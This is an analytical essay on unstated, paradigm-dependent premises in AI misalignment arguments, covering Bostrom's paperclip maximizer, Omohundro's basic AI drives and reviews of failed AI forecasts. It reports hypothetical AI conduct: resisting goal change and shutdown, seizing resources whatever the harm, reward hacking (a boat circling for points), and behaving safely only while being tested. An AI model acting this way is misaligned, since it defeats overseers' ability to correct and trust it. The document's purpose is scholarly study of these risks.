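# Paradigm-Bound Hidden Assumptions in Arguments about AI Misalignment

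## What it means for a premise to depend on a paradigm

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades over whether advanced AI will be misaligned and how much harm would follow. In a review of the main arguments in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found that some theorists consider human extinction the default outcome, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing for, and others doubt that the risk is significant.

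AI changed while the debate about misalignment went on. In 2003 a writer could naturally imagine programmers designing an AI's "goal system". The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, and no programmer writes the model's purpose into its code. An argument written with one kind of machine in mind may depend on a claim that is true only of that kind. Often the author left the claim unstated because it seemed obvious at the time, and people can keep repeating the argument after the claim stops being true. Reassuring arguments have the same weakness. For example, the argument that AI is safe because chatbots only answer questions depends on how companies offered AI to the public for a few years.

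### Hidden premises

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives this example: "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer." The conclusion follows only if George is not very strong, and a listener who knows George fills that in without noticing. A hidden premise is a claim like this, which the argument needs but its author leaves out. It matters because a critic can accept everything the author said and still reject the conclusion by rejecting the hidden premise.

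Finding the hidden premise is harder than the example suggests, because many different claims can complete the same argument. The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that one can complete any argument by adding its "associated conditional", the statement that if the premises hold then so does the conclusion. Any broader claim that entails this conditional also works, so there are endless candidates. For example, at least three claims would complete the argument that an AI system will resist anyone who tries to change its final goal because that goal is to make paperclips.

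- If this system's final goal is to make paperclips, it will resist anyone who tries to change that goal.
- Any system that chooses actions by their expected effect on one stored goal will resist changes to that goal.
- Any sufficiently intelligent system will resist changes to its goals.

The conditional about this one system only restates the argument. The claim about systems with a stored goal concerns a particular design, and an engineer could check whether a given machine has it. The claim about all intelligent systems is the broadest and the easiest to attack. If somebody builds a highly intelligent AI that lets people change its goals, that claim is false, but the claim about stored goals remains true and doesn't apply to the new machine. So whether a change of technology refutes an argument or only reduces the range of systems it covers depends on which premise the critic supplied.

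A common way to choose a missing premise is the principle of charity, which favors the reading that makes the argument most credible. This often means choosing the weakest premise that still connects the stated reasons to the conclusion. Govier is wary of taking this too far, because a repaired argument can be clear and convincing without being the one its author gave. She also distinguishes missing premises from the many other things every argument assumes, such as that its words refer to something. The hidden premises that matter here are those needed to get from the stated reasons to the conclusion.

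### Paradigms in science and in AI

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made "paradigm" a common word. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he reported that a sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of the term in the book, and he reduced them to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that members of a scientific community share. In the narrow sense, it is a single admired solution to a problem, which scientists use as a model for solving others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists Maxwell's mathematical treatment of the electromagnetic field among Kuhn's examples. On Kuhn's account, scientists mostly solve puzzles within their paradigm and look for a replacement only when troublesome failures accumulate.

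AI research partly fits Kuhn's account. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) examined what they call model-types, such as decision trees and neural networks. Researchers who commit to a model-type treat a striking success as a sign that it will do well on many other problems. For deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, that success came in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Researchers then choose problems, tools and tests that suit their model-type. Dotan and Milli also note that AI differs in an important way from the sciences Kuhn described, because a model-type is a way of building things rather than a set of hypotheses about the world.

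From here on, "paradigm" means a dominant way of building AI, including its architecture, training method and usual form of use. A premise is paradigm-bound if it is true, or well supported, only for AI built in one paradigm. This usage does not assume Kuhn's more controversial thesis that rival paradigms lack any common measure. Engineers can compare AI paradigms, for example by running a hand-written planner and a language model on the same computer and asking whether each stores a goal.

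One of Kuhn's observations does apply to arguments about AI misalignment. People defending a paradigm tend to assume it in their defence, and such an argument may persuade but cannot compel anyone who doesn't accept the assumption (Kuhn, 1962). For this reason, someone who pictures AI as a relentless planner and someone who pictures a chatbot can each find their own argument obvious.

### Four kinds of AI

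In the symbolic approach, programmers write an AI's rules and facts by hand. A simple route planner, for example, contains a map, a destination and a procedure that searches for a sequence of moves from the current position to the destination. The destination is the planner's goal, and it is stored in a known place where a programmer can read and change it.

An expected utility maximizer is a theoretical model of an agent, which theorists can reason about even if nobody has built one. The agent assigns every possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility. For each available action *a*, it adds up the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the action with the highest total, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an exact example in which utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the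 seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The definition specifies which action the agent picks but not how to build the agent.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Designers choose the reward but do not specify how to do the task. Bales and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded points. The agent found that it could collect points indefinitely by steering in circles, and did that instead of winning the race.

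The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build language models, which are neural networks trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge quantity of mostly human text. Post-training then refines the network, partly through reinforcement learning. The reward comes from a model of human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and from checkable success, such as code that passes its tests, in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Finally, developers combine the model with other software, as in ChatGPT, a system built around models such as GPT-5. When developers add memory, web access and control of a computer, the model can work as an agent, and its users often state the goal in ordinary language.

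These kinds overlap. A language model trained with RLHF or RLVR is partly a product of reinforcement learning, and a theorist can ask how closely any AI's choices resemble those of a utility maximizer.

### The paperclip argument in six premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the most famous story about misalignment in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In the story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human minds in practically every field. The superintelligence's top goal turns out to be to make paperclips, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

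Bostrom offered this as something that could happen. As an argument that it *would* happen, the story needs at least six premises, only some of which he stated. A premise can depend on the AI's architecture, meaning its parts and how it selects actions, or on the training method that gave the AI its abilities and aims. It can also depend on deployment, meaning what people connect the AI to, what they ask of it and how closely they watch it.

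1. Programmers write a final goal into the system, and by mistake the goal is paperclips. *(Architecture)*
2. A system can be far more intelligent than people and still have this goal. *(None of the three directly; it turns on what "intelligent" means)*
3. The goal stays fixed, and the system resists attempts to change it. *(Architecture)*
4. The system pursues the goal without limit, so that no number of paperclips is enough. *(Architecture; training, if the goal is learned)*
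5. The system can plan and act across the whole world, where the resources people live on are also useful for making paperclips. *(Training and deployment)*
6. The system becomes too powerful to stop before anyone notices the mistake and corrects it. *(Training and deployment)*

Readers can mistake a different premise for the original, as happened with Premise 1. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the story to be about an AI that had received the wrong instruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom the entry credits with first mentioning the idea, has since said he meant that people try to give the AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. Both versions supply the rest of the argument with an AI bent on paperclips. But the first requires an architecture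 in which a goal can be written, and the second requires a training process that produces accidental goals, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The entry mixes the two when it concludes that a dependably safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them. With an agent built on a language model, a user could also simply type the goal in, and the premise would then depend on how the agent is deployed.

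Every version assumes that the AI has some kind of goal. Bales and colleagues say this assumption may need more scrutiny. They report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends it by arguing that systems that competently pursue goals are useful for complex work, so developers may build them on purpose or training may produce them unintentionally. Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, replies that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.

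Bostrom supported premise 3 by arguing that an agent that judges every option by its present goal will count a change of goal as a loss, because it would then do less to achieve the present one. He limited this argument to systems that have a "definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and added that it need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal. The Alignment Forum entry omits this condition. It defines an artificial general intelligence as "simply an optimization process", a maximizer of a utility function, so the fixed goal follows from the definition.

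Bostrom also used the premise to argue that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, and he recommended an explicit goal architecture for that reason. If the premise fails for language models, neither pessimists nor optimists can use it to argue that a model's goals, bad or good, will last.

Premise 4 is easy to miss because it depends on a few words. In one passage of Bostrom's paper the goal is to make "as many paperclips as possible", and in another it is just to manufacture paperclips. A factory manager has the second goal and stops at the end of the shift. Capping the goal doesn't fully solve the problem for a strict utility maximizer. If it values only having a million paperclips, it can still gain by raising the probability that it has them from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and more resources may help with that. The premise depends largely on the rule of always choosing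 the highest total, and whether any real system follows such a rule depends on how it was made.

Premise 2 is much less tied to a particular technology. Bostrom (2012) named it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this is true only if intelligence means skill in choosing means. They think a system able to reflect on its goals would not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues doubt this, because many people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflection changing their goals. They take more seriously the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the goals future systems actually acquire, which human intentions and training will constrain. The orthogonality thesis is about which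 goals are possible, so it doesn't settle which ones those systems will acquire. Premise 5 raises a similar question about means. It relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same means, such as survival and resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for this thesis in 2008.

On premise 6, Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". Developers now alternate training with testing, then monitor and update their systems after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. That gives them more chances to catch a mistake than the scenario allows. How much those chances help depends on whether the tests reveal the mistake, and one danger Bales and colleagues list is a system that appears safe during development but behaves differently once people rely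 on it.

### Limited truth and limited evidence

Some premises are false of every system in question. For example, the argument that AI will stay rare because each copy costs as much as the original fails under any paradigm, because software is cheap to copy. The premise that an AI has a written top goal depends on the paradigm, since it is true of a route planner but not of a language model fresh from pretraining. Showing that today's leading models lack such a goal restricts the paperclip argument to other designs. It does not show that nobody will build an AI with such a goal, which Bostrom advised people to do.

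A premise's truth can change especially fast when it depends on how a model is deployed. "This model can affect the world only through what it tells people" may become false within a day if a developer connects the same model to a web browser and a payment account, even without retraining it.

In other cases the paradigm limits the evidence for a premise but may not affect whether the premise is true. One example is the claim that a system pursuing a stated target will often miss what its designer meant. People have suspected this since the story of King Midas, and it may hold for hand-written planners, RL agents and language models alike. But much of the experimental support comes from RL agents in games, such as the boat that went in circles. This evidence has some bearing on RLHF and RLVR, because those methods also use a reward. It has less bearing on pretraining, where the network learns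 to predict text and earns no reward for acting. The claim may still be true when the technology changes, but researchers have to test it again.

Optimistic premises can also depend on a paradigm. Suppose language models usually understand what people mean by a request because they were pretrained on human writing. Their success is then good evidence about other models made this way, but much weaker evidence about an AI that acquired most of its abilities through reinforcement learning. Such an AI might still understand people just as well.

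## Failed AI forecasts of 1955–1999 and the first tools for finding their assumptions

Old forecasts about AI are useful for studying hidden premises because people can now check which premises were wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, described several ways to examine AI predictions and tried them on five famous ones. Four date from 1955 to 1999: the Dartmouth conference proposal that gave the field its name, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field, John Searle's Chinese room argument, and Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The fifth is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument about the drives that advanced AI would develop.

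Like people who argue about misalignment now, the writers in the four older cases had to use the machines they knew to reason about machines that nobody had built, although misalignment was not their main subject.

### Four ways to examine a prediction

The simplest tool is to extract from an argument a claim that could turn out false. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, and Lucas held that a human can see that it is true. His argument puts no limit on what a machine could do, so it is hard to test. Armstrong and colleagues extract the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They accept that an author may reject the extracted claim and warn critics not to pick a version just because it makes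 the argument look foolish.

Lucas's argument also illustrates the search for hidden assumptions. Gödel's theorem applies to an idealized system that can prove everything its rules allow, which neither real people nor real computers can do. So Lucas needed to assume that a program running on an actual machine is more like the idealized system than like a person. The two sides can now argue directly about whether that is right. Because critics may include assumptions that the author never consciously held, they can easily keep adding more. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests stopping when most parties could agree that the listed assumptions are what they really disagree about.

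Some forecasts extend a trend without explaining it, so they have no stated premises to examine. The counterfactual resiliency check was invented for these forecasts. It tests whether the model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (Armstrong, 2012) describes two versions. A critic can imagine changing the past trend while keeping the predicted outcome, or changing the outcome while keeping the trend. If either is easy to imagine, the model is probably wrong or depends on an unstated condition.

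Armstrong tried this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. Hanson used their timing to predict another about three centuries after the industrial revolution, probably through AI or software copies of human brains. Armstrong found the inputs easy to change. A different climate could have delayed farming, and the ancient Greeks might have started to industrialize. He could also change the outcome without changing the economic history. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice up for copying, and the copies could have arrived in the 1960s.

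Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was much harder to disrupt. Armstrong imagined Intel going bankrupt early or nobody discovering photolithography, the technique for printing circuits on chips, but the trend did not clearly stop in either case. It seemed to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe.

Armstrong called the check "very informal and subjective", and his readers found weaknesses. One pointed out that moving the industrial revolution back two thousand years would only shorten the interval since farming from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might shift Hanson's forecast by a decade. Another suspected that Moore's law looked sturdy only because it had about 25 data points and Hanson's model had four. The check also relies on the critic's own view of history, so it can show that a model conflicts with that view but not which of them is wrong.

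The last tool separates "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes reliably from work and money, and people can often predict it fairly well. Insight is progress that needs a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied for more than a century without proving. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive when computers matched some measure of the brain, such as its operations per second. They assumed, often without argument, that AI needs only grind.

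### What the collected dates show

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range. The predicted years had a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding those after 2100. Over a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

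Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. The researchers agreed with Grace, but the 2014 paper had already repeated the finding.

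A cleaned version of the data does contain differences between groups. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 entries, the median date predicted since 2000 is 2033 for people working on artificial general intelligence, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, of whom there were only six. These differences don't show that the experts were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that the people most optimistic about a field may be the ones who choose to enter it.

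In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) maintained that experts are still poor at predicting when AI will arrive. They disagree widely, many of their predicted dates have passed, and psychologists have found that some tasks give people little chance to develop expertise. The psychological finding doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts do best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and someone predicting human-level AI can do neither.

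Public predictions are also a biased sample of what researchers believed. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the six public predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, but the median answer in an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie was 50 years. Michie apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so his figure is rough. Still, it suggests that the famous failed forecasts came from unusually confident people.

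A date alone gives a critic little to examine. The four famous cases are more useful because their authors gave reasons.

### Dartmouth and the order of difficulty

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these goals in a summer.

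The proposers were about as expert as anyone could be. Claude Shannon had founded information theory and Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701 computer. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposers' confidence came partly from assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Computers could already do complicated mathematics, which takes people years to learn. On that assumption, ordinary English, which every child learns, shouldn't be much of a problem.

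Some things people do easily turned out to be very hard for AI. Roboticists later gave the name Moravec's paradox to the general pattern that abstract reasoning needs little computation, while seeing and moving need a great deal. Part of the difficulty came from how people built AI in 1955, which was by writing rules for it to follow. A programmer can write down the rules of arithmetic because people learn them as rules, but nobody can write down everything they do when they understand a sentence.

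The proposers openly addressed a second assumption. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from a machine like it had to believe that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. They admitted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that used the machines fully. This assumes that intelligence will come from programs people write. Yet their proposal also lists "neuron nets" as a topic, including how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts.

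Armstrong and colleagues judged the predictions "very wrong" and added that nobody had accomplished the tasks even by 2014. Since then, language models have become able to use language and solve many problems that once only humans could solve. The conjecture that machines could do these things now looks much better than in 2014, although the proposers badly underestimated the effort.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

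The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of this optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such claims with results. A chess program that Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A computer proof in geometry that had been celebrated as new was already known to Pappus, around the year 300. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, and Dreyfus called the result an unequivocal failure.

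Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He explained this by arguing that people tolerate ambiguity, pick out what is essential, and use a background awareness he called fringe consciousness, while the programs of the time searched through possibilities by trial and error and rules of thumb. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed because he was often right for the right reasons. Programs that relied on explicit rules did struggle with ambiguous language for decades.

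Dreyfus had a good argument about the limits of those programs, but he wrongly extended it to the machines that ran them. He concluded that progress in the remaining areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing example. The hidden premise is that a digital computer can process information only as the programs of 1965 did. But a digital computer can also simulate a network of artificial neurons that learns from examples. Language models are such networks, and they handle ambiguity well.

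This mistake could have been spotted in 1965, since the Dartmouth proposal had mentioned neural networks ten years earlier. In a later essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described two rival schools, one built on symbols and logic and the other on simulated neurons, learning and statistics. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, described the failing dream as a computer "programmed with rules and facts", which is a narrower target than the digital computer in general.

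Some readers doubted that Dreyfus deserved much credit. In the discussion of *AI prediction case study 2*, an earlier version of this analysis that Armstrong posted online, one commenter compared him to an algorithm that always gives the most common answer, since anyone who says "never" to every proposed achievement will be right for a long time without understanding anything. Another replied that Dreyfus had explained why the programs would fail. His explanation reveals which premise his predictions depended on, which a record of correct predictions alone doesn't. It also makes clear why his success stopped when the method changed.

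### Searle and claims drawn from a thought experiment

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules let him match symbols by shape and hand back answers that people outside can't tell from a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He discussed programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories, but said that the argument covered "any Turing machine simulation" of the mind.

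The argument is therefore about programs in general and makes no prediction about how well they will perform. Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will fail, because its supporters credit simple programs with understanding they don't have.
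- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

The prediction about symbolic AI has the best support. The program SHRDLU, for example, could follow an instruction to pick up a big red block, but its symbol labelled "red" didn't give it a grasp of redness that it could use elsewhere. The authors think the field's move away from symbolic AI also confirms the prediction about philosophy. That seems too generous, since researchers could have abandoned the approach simply because it worked badly.

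They considered it too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components, and later developments have mostly shown how vague it is. If simulated neurons count as brain-like, the success of neural networks supports it. Searle would not have counted them, since a simulated network is still a program. By his standard, the most capable systems so far are ordinary software. The prediction also assumes that understanding is easier to imitate for a system that has it. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument should now doubt that assumption, because language models answer questions fluently and, on his view, understand nothing.

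A testable claim extracted from an argument can therefore cover a different range of machines than the argument does. Searle's argument covers every program, but the best-supported claim taken from it covers only symbolic AI, so the failure of symbolic AI is weak evidence for his original conclusion.

### Kurzweil's score

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for specific dates in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He supported them with a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that covered both the evolution of life and the growth of technology. Armstrong and colleagues rejected the general law after a counterfactual check, since a meteor impact or a worse plague could easily have changed the timing of these developments. They found the law much more robust when restricted to computing, because that trend had already continued through several changes of hardware and so didn't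 depend on any one kind of chip.

To measure Kurzweil's accuracy, they divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part. Each worked through the statements in a random order. Together they made 531 assessments:

| Assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
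| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

The volunteers judged the predictions favourably 42 per cent of the time, which the authors considered impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil's own count was far higher. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct.

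Some of the difference probably comes from how each side treated vague words. The volunteers' instructions, which Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil*, allowed predictions two extra years but ruled out giving ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be clear enough for somebody in 1999 to profit from believing it. The instructions gave the example "Two mighty towers will fall", which in hindsight seems to describe the attacks of September 2001 but could have meant almost anything beforehand.

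Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement. The volunteers' score for his predictions does not test whether growth in computing is enough to produce human-level AI. Anyone who claims it is enough must also assume that the remaining work is grind, meaning sustained effort without new insights.

### Hindsight and the authors' own assumption

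Hindsight makes old errors look obvious and can make a lucky guess look like knowledge. People also sometimes misremember having been right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore tried to judge each forecast by what people knew at the time. They used the original text and ignored later explanations, so they gave Dreyfus no credit for saying afterwards that he had never called AI achievements impossible.

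A careful reader who judged the predictions this way in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth proposers over Dreyfus. The proposers were leading experts with a detailed plan and practical experience of computers, while Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts and had little but his own judgement to support him. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that its tools are worth using but "provide only weak evidence" about which predictions are reliable.

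Their precautions did less to protect the search for hidden assumptions. They already knew about Moravec's paradox when they looked for what the Dartmouth group had missed, so they were likely to find it. Their own conclusions are a fairer test, because the events that bear on them happened after 2014.

The main lesson they drew from Dartmouth was that "programming simple-seeming concepts into computers can be very difficult," which they thought AI developers had finally learned. This is true of symbolic AI, where a programmer has to spell out what a word such as "culture" means. But as a general guide to how hard AI would be, it assumes that machines get their concepts from programmers. Language models get theirs from pretraining on text, and they use the word "culture" competently even though nobody wrote a definition of it into them. The authors make the same assumption in discussing misalignment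 when they call human morality "very complicated to encode in a computer".

The paper's own tools could have exposed this. It used humans as possible counterexamples when examining Omohundro's argument, and a child would have been a counterexample here, since children learn most words without hearing a definition. A counterfactual check also works. If researchers had concentrated on neural networks from 1956 onward, they might never have thought of programming as the way to give a machine a concept. There was also recent evidence, since a neural network had won the ImageNet contest in 2012 by learning to recognize objects from labelled pictures. Recognizing a dog in a photograph is far from understanding "culture", so it was reasonable in 2014 to doubt that learning would go that far, but the paper didn't mention the possibility.

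Concepts are still very difficult to write out in code, but that is no longer a good reason to expect machines to lack them. However, a machine that has learned a moral concept will not necessarily act on it.

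## Arguments from utility maximization, from 2008

The fifth prediction that Armstrong and colleagues examined in 2014 was Stephen Omohundro's account of the drives of advanced AI, which is directly about misalignment. Omohundro gave no dates and described machines that nobody had built, so critics have to examine his reasoning and can't score the prediction the way volunteers scored Kurzweil's.

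### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced AI "of any design" to have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and he presented it in Memphis that March.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of the Memphis presentation, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The definition did not depend on whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

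Faster algorithms would improve every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to rewrite its own software. But a careless rewrite could permanently change its goal. The robot would therefore study itself first and work out exactly what its goal is, even if its designers left it "buried, encoded in an algorithm". Omohundro expected the robot to end up with an explicit utility function, which it would protect because a robot that stopped valuing chess would play less chess. It would resist shutdown for the same reason. Since more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, it would try to get them without caring whom it hurt.

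He didn't think designers could prevent self-improvement just by forbidding it, because a robot that could not edit its own code might build a second machine to run an edited version. He allowed for a few exceptions to goal protection. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the change to its rivals to deter them.

Ordinary chess programs do none of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, argues that this is because a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of positions it searches. The program compares moves, and no move on the board corresponds to guarding a power cable or stealing a computer. This is a good answer to the claim that any program skilled at chess will have these drives.

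The objection depends on the architecture, though. Omohundro was discussing systems with some ability to model the future effects of their actions, and his robot needs a model that includes its own power switch. He had in mind a general planner with a chess goal, not a chess program that plans only within chess.

### Bostrom's two theses

In 2012 Bostrom restated Omohundro's idea more cautiously. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

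Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, but he qualified it with "in principle". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. In a footnote Bostrom added that the thesis doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal.

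The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also gave exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own. Bostrom argued informally and claimed only a tendency. Other researchers later proved theorems about power-seeking in simplified agents.

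Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values.

Bostrom also said there were at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. We can know which goal its programmers succeeded in giving it, know which human brain somebody copied to make it, or reason from the means that almost any goal calls for. Language models fit this list badly, because nobody engineers their goals directly and they aren't copies of any person's brain. Bostrom left room for other ways, but neither of the two sources of goals he named resembles a training process whose results surprise the developers.

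### The theorem and the money pump

Omohundro went further than Bostrom by claiming that advanced AI would come to behave as an expected utility maximizer. He relied on a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives the possible outcomes certain probabilities. It has four conditions:

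- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

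If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when Σ P(*o* | L) × U(*o*) is greater than Σ P(*o* | M) × U(*o*). Continuity lets us assign these utilities. If an agent likes Memphis best and Chicago least, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If the agent then values a guaranteed trip to New York exactly as much as a 60 per cent chance of Memphis and a 40 per cent chance of Chicago, New York has a utility of 0.6.

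The theorem doesn't show that any real agent will meet the conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to fill this gap by showing that an agent that violates the conditions can lose something and get nothing in return. The best-known kind is the money pump.

Omohundro's example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis with a dollar and will pay one cent to move to a city it prefers. It pays a cent to go to Chicago, another to go to New York, and a third to return to Memphis, leaving it with 97 cents. Each lap costs three cents, so after 33 laps it has one cent left and has gained nothing.

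According to Omohundro, markets and evolution remove such weaknesses only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses nobody had exploited yet, and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would become the rational agent of economic theory.

Bostrom was less convinced by this kind of argument. He discussed a similar one, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss to anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability. He didn't think this gave agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping its inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

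### Four hidden assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true, because each step toward the drives makes the chess robot better at achieving its goal, and nothing in its original programming prevents it from taking that step. They thought the strong claim needed more support than Omohundro had given it.

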